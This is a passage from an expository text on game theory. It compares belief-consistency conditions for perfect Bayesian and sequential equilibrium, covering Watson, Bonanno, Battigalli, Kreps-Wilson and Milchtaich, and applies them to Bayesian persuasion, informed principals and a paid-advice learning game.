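Checking every division into parts would be laborious in a large game, and Watson lets the analyst decide how many to check. A moderate version covers only information sets where everything the player has learned splits into two separate facts. In finite games, this version is enough to guarantee subgame perfection and make the one-step test valid. Plain consistency is also defined for infinite games, such as those in which a coordinator can choose any fee in a range.

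### Ranking histories by plausibility

Bonanno takes a different approach, based on a theory of how a rational person revises her beliefs. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed the theory, and Bonanno calls his condition *AGM-consistency* after them. It requires a single ranking of all histories from most to least plausible, with ties allowed, that meets these conditions:

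- Adding an action to a history never makes it more plausible. An action leaves the plausibility unchanged if the strategies give it positive probability, and lowers it otherwise.
- Chance moves never lower plausibility.
- At each information set, the player assigns positive probability to the most plausible histories there and to no others.

Bonanno also requires that, within each level of plausibility, a single probability distribution account for all the beliefs and agree with the strategies. Bayes' rule therefore still applies after a surprise, as long as players follow their strategies from then on.

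This excludes the surprise consignment. The dealer is certain the painting is genuine, so "genuine, consigned" must rank above "copy, consigned". Her strategy is to offer whatever he consigns, so the offer doesn't lower either history's rank, and "genuine, consigned, offered" still ranks above "copy, consigned, offered". So the collector must believe the painting is genuine too.

But the ranking allows the surprise offer to change the collector's belief about the painting. When the owner always consigns, "genuine, consigned" and "copy, consigned" are equally plausible. An offer is contrary to the dealer's strategy, so it must make both less plausible, but not necessarily by the same amount. If "genuine" becomes less plausible than "copy", Bonanno's equilibrium allows the collector to conclude that the painting is a copy, even though the dealer who made the offer doesn't know whether it is.

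Bonanno gives an example of a subgame-perfect equilibrium that his condition rules out. Player 1 can choose a, b or c, and plans to choose c, which ends the game. If he chooses b, player 2 then chooses d or e, and plans to choose d. Player 3 moves after a, after b and d, or after b and e, without knowing which. Her planned action is best only after b and e. To justify it, she would have to believe that both player 1 and player 2 departed from their plans. The ranking excludes this belief, because b followed by d is in the same information set and is more plausible.

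The condition covers every finite game, and one can check it by trying to build the ranking and looking for a contradiction. Konicki and colleagues, who adopt Bonanno's equilibrium, do this by computer in time proportional to the number of histories times the square of the largest number of actions at any point. Their written definition is looser than Bonanno's, though, because it requires Bayes' rule only on path. Read literally, it would allow the surprise consignment with d = 0.7 and b = 0.3, which Bonanno's definition excludes. Both histories would then be equally plausible to both people, but the beliefs would still differ enough to stop the owner from consigning.

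### One system of beliefs for every event

Battigalli's 1996 *independence condition* rules out both the surprise offer and the surprise consignment. It begins with a *conditional-probability system*, which gives a probability distribution over strategies after every possible event, including events of probability zero. The distributions must fit together. If event X lies within Y, and Y lies within Z, then

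P(X given Z) = P(X given Y) × P(Y given Z).

Everyone's beliefs come from the same system, so the dealer and the collector cannot disagree about a consignment. The condition also requires that learning about one part of the strategies not change the relative probabilities within the other parts, so the dealer's offer gives no information about the painting.

The drawback of a conditional-probability system is its size. The painting game has 2 states, 4 strategies for the owner, 2 for the dealer and 2 for the collector, which makes 32 combinations. The system covers every non-empty set of these combinations, or 2³² − 1 events, over four billion. Bonanno objects that this is far more structure than a game needs, since players receive only a few pieces of information. Nobody would list all the events by hand, but Watson thinks that checking independence is in effect as hard as checking Kreps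 and Wilson's condition, and says that applied theorists have not adopted it.

### Vanishing mistakes

Kreps and Wilson imagine that every player has a small chance of taking each available action by mistake, so Bayes' rule applies everywhere. An assessment is *fully consistent* if some sequence of such strategies approaches the equilibrium strategies and the resulting Bayesian beliefs approach the equilibrium beliefs. A sequential equilibrium is a fully consistent assessment that is also sequentially rational.

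In the case of the surprise offer, suppose that the dealer makes an offer by mistake with probability ε. She can't tell a genuine painting from a copy, so ε is the same for both:

b = ½ε / (½ε + ½ε) = ½.

This holds however small ε becomes, so the collector cannot believe that the painting is a copy. For the surprise consignment, let the owner consign a genuine painting by mistake with probability ε₁ and a copy with probability ε₂. Then

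d = b = ε₁ / (ε₁ + ε₂).

The dealer and the collector must hold the same belief, but it can be any probability. It approaches 1 if ε₁ is ε and ε₂ is ε², and 0 if we swap them.

Full consistency also excludes some less obvious beliefs. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, describes four players who should all choose R, and a fifth who learns that exactly two of them chose L. Let p₁₂ be the probability that these two were players 1 and 2, and so on for the other pairs. If mistakes are independent, then p₁₂p₃₄ = p₁₃p₂₄ = p₁₄p₂₃. The fifth player therefore can't assign probability 1/2 to players 1 and 2 and probability 1/2 to players 3 and 4, because the first product would be 1/4 and the others 0.

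Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, but the definition doesn't extend to games with infinitely many actions. It is also hard to apply, because showing that an assessment qualifies means finding a sequence of mistakes that works at all information sets at once, and showing that it fails means ruling out every such sequence. Bonanno offers an easier way to show that an assessment fails. An assessment is fully consistent only if each history can be given a whole-number score for implausibility, such that an action adds the same amount at every history in an information set. In the surprise offer, both consigned paintings start with the same score, but an offer would have to add more to the genuine painting's score than to the copy's, so the assessment fails.

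A player whose beliefs satisfy full consistency cannot always explain them by a single conjecture about her opponents' strategies. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that she could, but *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) gives a counterexample, which Milchtaich reproduces. A chance move that nobody sees decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. Players 1 and 3 can each quit or proceed, without knowing who is first. In every Nash equilibrium both quit, so player 2 never gets to move.

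Player 2's equilibrium strategy makes sense only if, on getting a move, she would think that either player 1 or player 3 might have proceeded. A single conjecture that explains this belief must have both of them proceeding at least some of the time. But one of them has yet to move, and under sequential rationality player 2 must assume that he will quit, which contradicts that conjecture.

### How the rules compare

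| Rule | Surprise offer | Surprise consignment | Games covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Allowed | Allowed | Finite and infinite |
| Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions | Excluded | Excluded | Finite multistage, with observed actions and independent types |
| Watson's plain consistency | Excluded | Allowed | Finite and infinite |
| Bonanno's plausibility ranking | Allowed | Excluded | Finite |
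| Battigalli's independence condition | Excluded | Excluded | Finite |
| Kreps and Wilson's vanishing mistakes | Excluded | Excluded | Finite |

Watson proves that, for finite games, full consistency implies Battigalli's condition, which implies plain consistency, which implies minimal consistency, the condition behind the one-step test. Battigalli's condition is weaker than full consistency in general, but the two are equivalent in games with "observable deviators", where a surprised player can always tell who departed from the plan.

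Bonanno proves that every sequential equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in his sense, and that every such equilibrium is subgame perfect. He also shows that neither converse holds.

Neither Watson's plain consistency nor Bonanno's condition implies the other. The surprise offer satisfies Bonanno's condition but not plain consistency, while the surprise consignment satisfies plain consistency but not Bonanno's condition. Watson draws the same distinction in general terms, noting that Bonanno's definition and others like it require more agreement between players but do not require a player to update separately about separate things.

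In the class of games Fudenberg and Tirole study, every sequential equilibrium satisfies their conditions. If all beliefs must also come from a single conditional-probability system, the conditions are equivalent to full consistency in those games. Watson similarly proves that, under a version of plain consistency that uses such a system, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium has the same outcome as some sequential equilibrium.

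"No signalling what you don't know" seems the easier of the two ideas to defend. A collector who thinks that the dealer's offer reveals a copy can't explain how the dealer could have known. It is less obvious why two people should agree about an event that neither has seen. Experience can bring their beliefs together only on the path, because they have no experience of what happens off it.

### When an equilibrium rests on one arbitrary belief

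In the second wrapped-book game, even the strictest rule in the table allows the assessment in which the giver never offers and the recipient would believe that a surprise offer contained the Star Trek manual. Her belief is fully consistent if the giver's mistakes are much more likely when he has the manual, so this assessment is a sequential equilibrium. If his mistakes were much more likely when he had the reference, she would accept, and he would want to make offers. The game does not specify which mistakes are more likely.

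Milchtaich objects that equilibria of this kind require players' strategies to be optimal but allow their off-path beliefs to be largely arbitrary. The usual defence of equilibrium is that it describes a self-enforcing convention. Milchtaich argues that a belief about something that never happens is neither self-enforcing nor a convention.

His alternative is *agnostic sequential equilibrium*. It requires a player's planned action to be at least as good as every other action under every reasonable belief, whereas the older concepts require this under only one. Milchtaich defines reasonable beliefs through the simplest explanations of a surprise. Each explanation is a set of unplanned actions that makes the information set reachable, but would not if any one of them were removed. Assuming that these actions happened and that everyone otherwise followed the strategies, Bayes' rule then gives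 one belief for each set. Milchtaich calls these beliefs "strongly consistent", but Watson uses that name for Battigalli's condition, so we will call them *parsimonious*.

When the giver never offers, a surprise offer has two parsimonious explanations. Either he offered the reference, in which case b is 1 and the recipient should accept, or he offered the manual, in which case b is 0 and she should refuse. No plan is best under both, so the equilibrium in which he never offers is not an agnostic sequential equilibrium. The equilibrium in which he randomises is one, because every information set is on path and Bayes' rule determines every belief.

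Milchtaich proves that a strategy profile is an agnostic sequential equilibrium exactly when it forms a sequential equilibrium with every fully consistent belief system. The proof uses the fact that every parsimonious belief is fully consistent, and every fully consistent belief is a weighted average of parsimonious ones. Averaging beliefs averages the expected payoffs with the same weights, so an action that is best under all the parsimonious beliefs is best under every fully consistent belief. This makes the condition easier to check, since one can ignore mistakes and test a short list of beliefs. A parsimonious explanation also never implies that someone will depart from the plan later, so Kreps and Ramey's problem does not arise.

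However, an agnostic sequential equilibrium may not exist. Kreps and Ramey's game has none, because player 2's strategy is not optimal under either of the parsimonious beliefs. A much simpler game also has none. Player 1 can stay out or choose L or R, and player 2 responds to L or R without seeing which was chosen. Staying out is always best for player 1, so player 1 will certainly stay out. But player 2's best response to L differs from her best response to R, so no complete plan for her meets the requirement.

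Milchtaich's remedy is to leave some plans unspecified. An *agnostic sequential polyequilibrium* is a set of strategy profiles. A player's strategy may be left out only if one that remains does at least as well at every information set, whichever remaining profile the other players follow and whichever parsimonious belief the player holds. In the game just described, the set contains every profile in which player 1 stays out, so it predicts the outcome without specifying what player 2 would have done. A polyequilibrium always exists, but only because the set of all strategy profiles, which predicts nothing, counts as one.

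The approach can give precise answers, as in Milchtaich's example of a seller of information. A dollar is in a blue box or a yellow box with equal probability. The seller knows which and names a price. The buyer can pay and open the right box, or refuse and open one box of her choice. She has an even chance without his help, so the information is worth 50 cents to her. In perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the seller's payoff can be anything from 0 to 50 cents. If he is supposed to ask for 30 cents and asks for 40, the buyer may conclude that the money is in the blue box and open it without paying.

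An agnostic buyer can't rely on that interpretation. The seller might have asked for 40 cents only because the money was in the yellow box, in which case opening the blue one would get her nothing. She would also get nothing if she opened the yellow box and the money was in the blue one. Tossing a coin to choose a box would get her 50 cents on average, but paying leaves her with 60. No way of refusing is at least as good as paying under both beliefs, so we can't rule out that she would pay, and the seller can't be held to 30 cents. His only possible payoff in any agnostic sequential polyequilibrium is 50 cents.

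The concept applies to infinite games too, but it can give strange results when there is a continuum of possibilities. In an example that Milchtaich takes from Myerson and Reny, player 1 either lets chance draw a number between 0 and 1 or picks one himself, and player 2 sees only the number. Any particular number has probability zero under the random draw, so whatever number player 2 sees, the only parsimonious explanation is that player 1 picked it. Player 2 would therefore suspect him even if his strategy was to leave it to chance.

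Agnosticism also rules out equilibria that many economists would want to keep. In Spence's job-market model, it eliminates every equilibrium in which all workers choose the same education, because an employer can't exclude the possibility that an unusual choice comes from a highly productive worker. Using the players' payoffs to narrow down the beliefs can restore some equilibria. The best-known way to do this is Cho and Kreps's *intuitive criterion*, which rules out the belief that an unexpected action came from a type who could only do worse by taking it than in the equilibrium.

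Cho and Kreps illustrated this with a game in which a weak or strong man chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and an onlooker then decides whether to challenge him to a duel. In one equilibrium both types have beer, and in another both have quiche. The weak type gets more in the quiche equilibrium than he could get by drinking beer, so the onlooker should infer that a man who unexpectedly drinks beer is strong. This eliminates the quiche equilibrium. Neither equilibrium is agnostic at first, but the beer equilibrium becomes agnostic once the criterion has narrowed the beliefs. Restricting beliefs thus makes more equilibria agnostic while eliminating some sequential equilibria.

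### Surprises in the laboratory

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1994), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, tested whether people behave as such restrictions predict. In a *signalling game*, a sender learns his type and sends a message, and a receiver who sees only the message chooses an action. Each game in the experiment had one equilibrium that passed a given test and another that passed only the next weaker one. The tests ran from Nash equilibrium through sequential equilibrium, the intuitive criterion and *divinity* to still stricter requirements. Divinity also compares how readily different types would gain from a surprise message.

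Subjects tended to settle on the more refined equilibrium when the test was divinity or a weaker one. With stronger tests, the pattern was irregular and seemed to depend on the game. The receivers' choices generally fitted the equilibrium, but no single decision rule the experimenters considered explained the senders' choices.

The comparison between Nash and sequential equilibrium supports the idea that empty threats don't last, but it can't help us choose among the rules in the table. In a two-player signalling game, the sender knows his own type, so even vanishingly rare mistakes let the receiver believe anything about that type after a surprise message, and all six rules agree. An experiment to distinguish the rules would need a player like the dealer, who surprises others but has no private information to reveal.

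## Beliefs after the coordinator or an agent departs from the plan

Like the dealer in the painting game, a coordinator who commits before learning anything can surprise the agents, but he has no private information for a surprise to reveal. The agents' beliefs after an unexpected mechanism still matter because they determine the payoff he would get from announcing it.

### Full disclosure as an equilibrium

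In the two-state game, the coordinator gets 3/4 from his best test, which always recommends action 1 in state 1 and recommends it half the time in state 0. Watson describes a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the coordinator chooses full disclosure and gets only 1/2. In this equilibrium, if the coordinator announced his best test and it recommended action 1, the agent would be certain that the state was 0 and would refuse to take that action.

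To complete this equilibrium, suppose the agent reacts to every other unexpected test in the same way, unless she sees a result that could not occur in state 0. Such results occur only in state 1, which has probability 1/2, so no other test gives the coordinator more than 1/2. He therefore has no reason to abandon full disclosure. Each of the agent's choices is optimal given her beliefs, and her beliefs on the equilibrium path follow Bayes' rule.

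The same reaction can support many other outcomes. Suppose the planned test always recommends action 1 in state 1 and recommends it with probability y in state 0, for any y from 0 to 1/2. If the agent obeys this test and believes the worst after any other test, the coordinator gets (1 + y)/2 by following the plan and at most 1/2 by departing. The coordinator can therefore get any payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 in a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

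These equilibria require the agent to treat the coordinator's announcement of a test as evidence about the state. Suppose he announces an unexpected test with y = 1/4. If she starts from even odds, a recommendation of 1 would raise her belief in state 1 to 0.8, and she should obey. She can refuse only if the announcement had already lowered her belief from 1/2 to 1/3 or less. For a test with y = 0.05, it must have lowered her belief to 1/11 or less. The more truthful the unexpected test, the further its announcement must lower her belief in state 1, although the coordinator knew nothing about the state when he made it.

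### Separating the announcement from the result

Watson removes these equilibria by imagining that chance draws the state and runs every possible test at the start. The coordinator's choice then determines only which result the agent sees. When his best test unexpectedly recommends action 1, she learns two separate facts. He chose this test, which she had thought impossible, and the test gave a result of 1, which had probability 3/4. Plain consistency requires her to apply Bayes' rule to the second fact despite her surprise at the first:

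b = ½ / (½ + ¼) = 2/3.

The coordinator can now do better than full disclosure. Even if the agent refuses when indifferent, she obeys a test with y just below 1/2, which gives the coordinator a payoff of almost 3/4.

Watson proves a general version for games in which one player designs or sends information to others. After an unexpected observation, an agent may revise her opinion of the designer's strategy in any way. Given that opinion, she must calculate the probability of each state by conditioning the original probabilities on what she has seen. She can therefore attribute the surprise to a deviation by the designer, but not to a change in the original probabilities.

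*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) uses a definition of equilibrium that has the same effect, because it requires Bayes' rule after every test, whether or not the sender was expected to choose it. For any test, the agent's beliefs after the possible results must therefore average to her prior. The full-disclosure equilibrium fails this requirement, because her beliefs after the coordinator's best test average 0 instead of 1/2.

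Even when the agent's beliefs are correct, the agent's reaction to an unexpected move can deter the sender from making it if the agent is indifferent between actions. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a prosecutor decides what evidence to gather about a defendant who is guilty with probability 1/4. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but is indifferent between sentencing a convict to life in prison and to death. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence.

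If the judge always chooses life imprisonment, the prosecutor can get a payoff of 1/2. But in another equilibrium, the prosecutor gathers no evidence and the judge acquits. If the prosecutor had gathered evidence that led to a conviction, the judge would have imposed the death penalty. This threat is credible because the judge does no worse by carrying it out. The prosecutor's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

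Lipnowski and colleagues show that the sender's payoff is unique in finite games if every action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best action at some belief. The two-state game meets this condition because action 1 is the only best action when the belief is above 2/3, and action 0 is the only best action when it is below 2/3. The coordinator therefore gets 3/4 in every equilibrium under their definition.

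### Solving only part of the game

Most papers on such games skip these steps and treat each test as if someone else had imposed it. They so imply that the coordinator would choose the best test in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Watson's criticism applies to Kamenica and Gentzkow's influential 2011 article and to one of his own from 1996.

The usual method gives the right answer in the two-state game, but only under an unstated assumption about off-path beliefs. Other authors may assume something else. Watson notes that Krähmer (2021) did analyse a full game, and that one of its main results relies on an equilibrium much like the full-disclosure one.

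Redrawing the game tree can hide the problem. Suppose chance produces the test result before the agent acts but draws the state afterwards, with the appropriate probabilities. The state is then a future move, and even weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires players to predict future moves correctly, so the full-disclosure equilibrium disappears. Watson objects that two descriptions of the same strategic situation should not lead to different predictions.

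The trick also fails in some games. Watson imagines two copies of the two-state game played side by side, in which each coordinator sees the state of the other copy before choosing a test. The trick requires chance to draw each copy's state after that copy's agent acts. If the first state is drawn after the first agent acts, the second coordinator must wait for it, so the second agent acts later and the second state is drawn later still. But the first coordinator must see the second state before choosing a test, which happens before the first agent acts. At least one agent must therefore act after chance has drawn the state she cares about.

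### When an uninformed sender learns something later

Arieli and Stewart consider whether the same objection applies to their adviser, who runs tests in private and chooses which results to show. He knows nothing about the state when he designs the tests, but by the time he shows one to the agent, he knows how many he ran and how they turned out. An unexpected test may therefore affect her belief through more than its result.

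An unexpected test may therefore make her suspect that he is hiding something. Suppose he shows her a positive result that favours state 1 by 4 to 1. If she thinks he has concealed an equally strong negative result, which he could have known about, she is back at even odds and chooses action 0.

Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows the decision maker to hold any belief after an unexpected disclosure. They also consider a stricter definition, under which she must rule out any state in which the evidence could not have arisen. The adviser can still do as well as with full commitment if, whichever states the evidence leaves possible, she has a suitable response that keeps him from gaining by the unexpected disclosure. The two-state game meets this condition. Proof of state 1 would make her choose action 1, but she already chooses it whenever the state is 1, so he gains nothing by providing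 it.

### A coordinator who is informed before he commits

Suppose that the coordinator in the two-state game sees the state before announcing a test, and the agent knows this. The plan is full disclosure, but he announces the test with y = 1/2. She has good reason to think that the state is 0. In state 1, full disclosure would have led her to choose action 1 for certain, so he could gain from a different test only in state 0. She can now hold the pessimistic belief without assuming that he revealed something he didn't know.

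*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) describes a dilemma for such a coordinator. If he wants to conceal his information, his choice of mechanism must not depend on it, but the information may affect which mechanism he prefers. In our example, he could announce full disclosure in state 1 and the less truthful test in state 0, but the announcement would reveal the state. He does better to announce the less truthful test in both states. He loses nothing in state 1, where the test always recommends action 1, and he gets action 1 half the time in state 0. Myerson calls this kind of selection *inscrutable*.

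A less well-informed coordinator has less to reveal. Suppose he sees only a clue, which matches the state with probability q. At worst, the agent concludes from his announcement that the clue pointed to state 0, which lowers her belief in state 1 to 1 − q. If his test always recommends action 1 in state 1, she will obey it despite this belief as long as

y ≤ (1 − q)/(2q).

He can therefore guarantee himself an average payoff of (1 + y)/2 at the highest such y:

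| Probability that the clue is right | Agent's lowest belief after the announcement | Highest safe y | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

A clue that is right half the time gives the coordinator no information, so he is as secure as if he had no clue. As the clue becomes more accurate, agents can draw more damaging conclusions from an unexpected move, and the range of possible equilibrium payoffs widens.

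Prices can signal in the same way. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, study a seller who knows more than the buyer about an item's quality and names a price. Whatever the buyer infers from the price, she values the item at least as much as she would if she knew the seller had received his worst possible signal. They use this limit to prove a lower bound on how much of the potential gain from trade survives in equilibrium.

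The guarantee is weak if the worst signal is rare. In one of their examples, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller learns only whether it is below a threshold. In one equilibrium, only sellers with the low signal trade, because the buyer would take an unexpected offer as a sign of low quality. With a threshold of 0.1, this equilibrium achieves less than 1 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

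Plain consistency justifies the beliefs that Myerson assumes after an unexpected mechanism, but Watson finds another gap in Myerson's analysis. To check whether an agent would obey a recommendation, Myerson uses her beliefs *before* she receives it, so the check ignores recommendations that she considers impossible.

The two-state game shows why this matters. Suppose the coordinator sees the state but plans to stay silent, and the agent would take any other announcement as proof of state 0. If he announced full disclosure in state 1, the result would show her that the state is 1. A plan to choose action 0 even then would keep him silent. The plan would be optimal if judged before the result, because she would think that result impossible. But it is an empty threat, since action 1 is better once she knows that the state is 1. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out this plan because it requires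 her choice to be best after that result too.

### An agent who refuses to join

In the learning game, the coordinator has no private information when he announces f, so agents should still start from even odds even if the mechanism is unexpected. Wei and Anastasopoulos assume this for every *feasible* mechanism, meaning one that agents are willing to join and report to truthfully.

In equilibrium, everyone joins a feasible mechanism, so a refusal has probability zero. Wei and Anastasopoulos replace the agent's planned strategy with the one she must actually have followed, which refuses with some positive probability k. As before, β(w, m) is the public probability of state w and earlier reports m. After her refusal it becomes

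β(w, m) × k / Σ β(w, m) × k = β(w, m).

The fifth agent decides whether to refuse before receiving her signal, when she knows only what everyone else knows, so the unknown k cancels out. If she refuses after four +1 actions, the public belief in state +1 stays at 0.845. Plain consistency requires this because her refusal and the earlier record are separate facts. Vanishing mistakes give the same belief because she is equally likely to refuse by mistake whatever the state.

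Her subsequent action may still be informative. Let g(a | y) be the probability that she chooses action a after refusing and receiving signal y. The public belief becomes

β′(w, m) = β(w, m) Σ_y Q(y | w) g(a | y) / D,

where D is the sum of the numerator over all w and m. Suppose the first agent joined and chose +1, and the second refuses and chooses −1. An agent acting alone in his position would follow his own signal, so everyone infers that it was −1. The public belief in state +1 falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Plain consistency requires this update too. An unexpected refusal is no reason to ignore an action that the strategy explains.

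Wei and Anastasopoulos's shortcut from the signal count to the state has an error that appears in this case. The second agent made no report, so the coordinator's count is still 1 and the shortcut gives a probability of 0.70, even though everyone has seen evidence that cancels the first agent's signal. The proof of the shortcut omits what agents reveal by acting outside the mechanism. The coordinator can correct the error by adding any signal revealed this way to the count. Behaviour on the equilibrium path is unaffected because everyone joins there.

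A lie to the coordinator creates no such problem, because other agents cannot see the lie, and every record they do see could have come from honest reports.

### An action that no signal explains

Suppose the fifth agent refuses to join after four +1 actions and then chooses −1. Acting alone, she should choose +1 with either signal, so both values of g(−1 | y) are 0 and the formula gives 0/0. Because she is outside the mechanism, her action doesn't convey a recommendation from the coordinator. If she had joined and chosen −1, everyone would have known that the coordinator recommended it, and the public belief would have fallen to 0.30.

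Wei and Anastasopoulos assume that observers have no idea what strategy she followed. Let r₊ and r₋ be her probabilities of choosing −1 after signals of +1 and −1. Observers treat every pair of values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Only one pair, with both values equal to 0, makes her action impossible, and a single pair has probability zero. The average of both r₊ and r₋ is 1/2, so the update is

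β′(w, m) = β(w, m) Σ_y Q(y | w) × ½ / D = β(w, m).

The last step holds because the signal probabilities add up to 1 in each state, which leaves the same factor of ½ in the numerator and in D. Observers therefore ignore the action. Any distribution with equal averages for r₊ and r₋ would give the same result, not just a uniform one.

The general rules allow this belief but do not require it. If mistakes are much more common after a −1 signal, the action reveals that signal and lowers the public belief to 0.70. If they are much more common after a +1 signal, the public belief rises to 0.927. Vanishing mistakes and plain consistency can each justify any belief between these limits. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any belief at all.

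The choice affects how much the sixth agent would pay for advice. If the coordinator continues to follow the count of reports, the amounts are:

| What the fifth agent's −1 action reveals | Public belief in +1 | Most the sixth agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| A signal of −1 | 0.70 | 0.084 |
| Nothing | 0.845 | 0.030 |
| A signal of +1 | 0.927 | 0 |

The first interpretation seems the most realistic. In the cascade experiments, people put too much weight on their own signals, so someone who breaks a run of +1 actions probably has a −1 signal. Ignoring her action is convenient, but it doesn't reflect how people make mistakes very well.

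The equilibrium doesn't depend on this belief. The fifth agent has left by the time the sixth forms it, and her payoff doesn't depend on what later agents do. The coordinator chose f expecting everyone to join, so the fees he would collect after a refusal don't affect his choice. Beliefs after an unexpected mechanism do matter, because they affect his profit from announcing it.

### Mechanisms that agents would reject or lie to

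Wei and Anastasopoulos specify beliefs only after feasible mechanisms. A complete equilibrium must also specify what agents would do and believe after infeasible ones. Working this out is laborious but not difficult, because no agent's payoff depends on later agents' actions. For any f, we can start from even odds and take the agents in order, finding each one's best decisions and then updating the public belief.

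For example, suppose the coordinator follows the count from the start and charges Carol, the third agent, 0.10 for advice worth 0.084. She refuses, as everyone expects under this mechanism. The public belief after two +1 actions is 0.70, so she follows her own signal. Her action moves the public belief to 0.845 if she chooses +1 and to 0.50 if she chooses −1.

The updates must also use the reports that agents would actually make. Suppose the coordinator always recommends whatever an agent reports. After two +1 actions, the third agent would report +1 even if her signal were −1, so the public belief should stay at 0.845 when she chooses +1. An observer who assumed she reported honestly would wrongly raise it to 0.927.

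The equilibrium must also specify how agents break ties after every mechanism. Carol's fee of 0.084, for instance, depends on Bob reporting truthfully although he is indifferent. The coordinator can avoid relying on this tie by adding a little noise, such as recommending the opposite of what Ann reports 1 per cent of the time. Her action is then slightly less reliable than Bob's signal, so Bob strictly prefers to follow his signal. If the coordinator usually tells Bob to repeat Ann's action but very occasionally recommends whatever Bob reports, Bob strictly prefers to report truthfully. The coordinator must pay Ann and Bob about 0.004 each to accept these recommendations, but he can still charge Carol about 0.084. By reducing the noise, he can bring his profit as close to 0.084 as he likes. Lipnowski and colleagues show more generally that a sender can often use information in place of favourable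 tie-breaking.

### If agents saw their signals before deciding

A refusal reveals nothing only because agents decide whether to join before seeing their signals. If the fifth agent saw her signal first, she would pay 0.030 to join only after a signal of −1. Joining and refusing would then both have positive probability, so Bayes' rule would apply to each. A refusal would raise the public belief in state +1 from 0.845 to 0.927, and joining would lower it to 0.70 before she acted.

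The coordinator can charge the full 0.084 that the advice is worth after a −1 signal and still earn 0.030 from her on average. However, her decision then reveals her signal to everyone, including later agents he hopes to sell advice to.

If he wants her to join with either signal, he has to let her in free. A refusal is then off path again, but it may depend on her signal. Let k₊ and k₋ be the probabilities that she refuses by mistake after signals of +1 and −1. The odds on state +1 change from 0.845/0.155 to

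(0.845/0.155) × (0.7k₊ + 0.3k₋)/(0.3k₊ + 0.7k₋).

The two probabilities now cancel only if they are equal. Depending on their ratio, the public belief can be anything from 0.70 to 0.927, and plain consistency allows the same range.

The intuitive criterion would narrow the possible beliefs. Refusing free advice lowers an agent's chance of being right from 0.784 to 0.70 if her signal is −1, but leaves it at 0.927 if her signal is +1. Only an agent with a −1 signal would be sure to lose by refusing, so observers who see an agent refuse should conclude that her signal was +1 and raise their belief to 0.927.

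## Obedience: imposed by penalty or chosen by the agent

In the learning game, an agent who has joined obeys to avoid a fine. In the two-state game, she obeys because the recommended action is her best choice given her beliefs. When obedience is chosen, that decision must also be sequentially rational, and the agent might both lie and disobey.

### How large the fine must be

Suppose an agent in the learning game has received her recommendation and thinks it is right with probability r. She gets r if she obeys, and 1 − r minus the fine if she takes the other action. She therefore obeys if

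fine ≥ 1 − 2r.

The agent needs no fine to obey if she thinks the recommendation is at least as likely to be right as wrong (r ≥ 1/2). A fine of 1, the full value of being right, is enough even if she is certain the recommendation is wrong. Wei and Anastasopoulos assume a large penalty without giving a figure, but it never has to exceed 1.

Some mechanisms need a fine. For example, the coordinator can make Bob strictly prefer to follow his signal by recommending the opposite of Ann's report 1 per cent of the time. When that happens, Ann thinks the recommendation is right with probability 0.3, so the fine must be at least 0.4. If the coordinator always recommended whatever agents reported, the fine would have to grow with the signal count. At a count of 4, an honest agent with a signal of −1 would think her recommendation was right with probability 0.07, so the fine would have to be 0.85.

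However, that agent would report +1 instead and obey the resulting recommendation. A fine couldn't prevent this, because the coordinator can see her action but not her signal.

### The obedience inequality

Without a fine, the recommendation has to persuade. Let π(w) be the prior probability of state w, f(a | w) the probability that the coordinator recommends action a in that state, and u(a, w) the agent's payoff. After a recommendation of a, her belief in state w is

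P(w | a) = π(w) f(a | w) / Σ π(w) f(a | w).

She obeys if a gives her at least as high an expected payoff as any other action a′. The denominator is the same for every state and cannot be negative, so we can multiply it out of the comparison. That leaves the *obedience inequality*:

Σ_w π(w) f(a | w) [u(a, w) − u(a′, w)] ≥ 0, for every a′.

For a recommendation of 1 in the two-state game, this is ½x × 1 + ½y × (−2) ≥ 0, or y ≤ x/2, as before.

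The agent's belief is a ratio with f in both the numerator and the denominator, but the inequality is linear in f because each probability f(a | w) is multiplied by a fixed number. This makes the search for the best rule much easier. It also means that if the agent would obey each of two rules, she would obey a random mixture of them, provided she doesn't learn which one the coordinator is using. She may obey a mixture even if she wouldn't obey one of its parts alone. For example, the best rule in the two-state game is an equal mixture of full disclosure and always recommending action 1, although she would ignore the second rule on its own.

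In the learning game, the inequality for an agent who has honestly reported a signal of y is

Σ_m β(a, m) Q(y | a) f(a | m, y) ≥ Σ_m β(−a, m) Q(y | −a) f(a | m, y).

This is linear in the rule for the current agent. The rules for earlier agents also matter, because they affect β.

If the coordinator never makes a particular recommendation, every term in the inequality is zero and it reduces to 0 ≥ 0. The inequality therefore doesn't restrict off-path recommendations. Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict them either, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium does.

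### The learning game without a fine

Agents would obey the "no switch if indifferent" mechanism even without a fine. When everyone has joined and reported honestly, the coordinator always recommends an action that is best given the signal count and the agent's own signal, a fact Wei and Anastasopoulos use to prove that fees are never negative. The agent may not know the count, but an action that is best for every count that could have led to the recommendation is also best on average.

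It follows that she cannot gain by lying and disobeying together. Honesty and obedience already give her the best choice she could make if she knew the count herself, and no lie can teach her more than that. For the fifth agent after four +1 actions, with p = 0.3, the chances of being right are:

| Her signal | Her report | If she obeys | If she chooses +1 regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
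| +1 | −1 | 0.879 | 0.927 |
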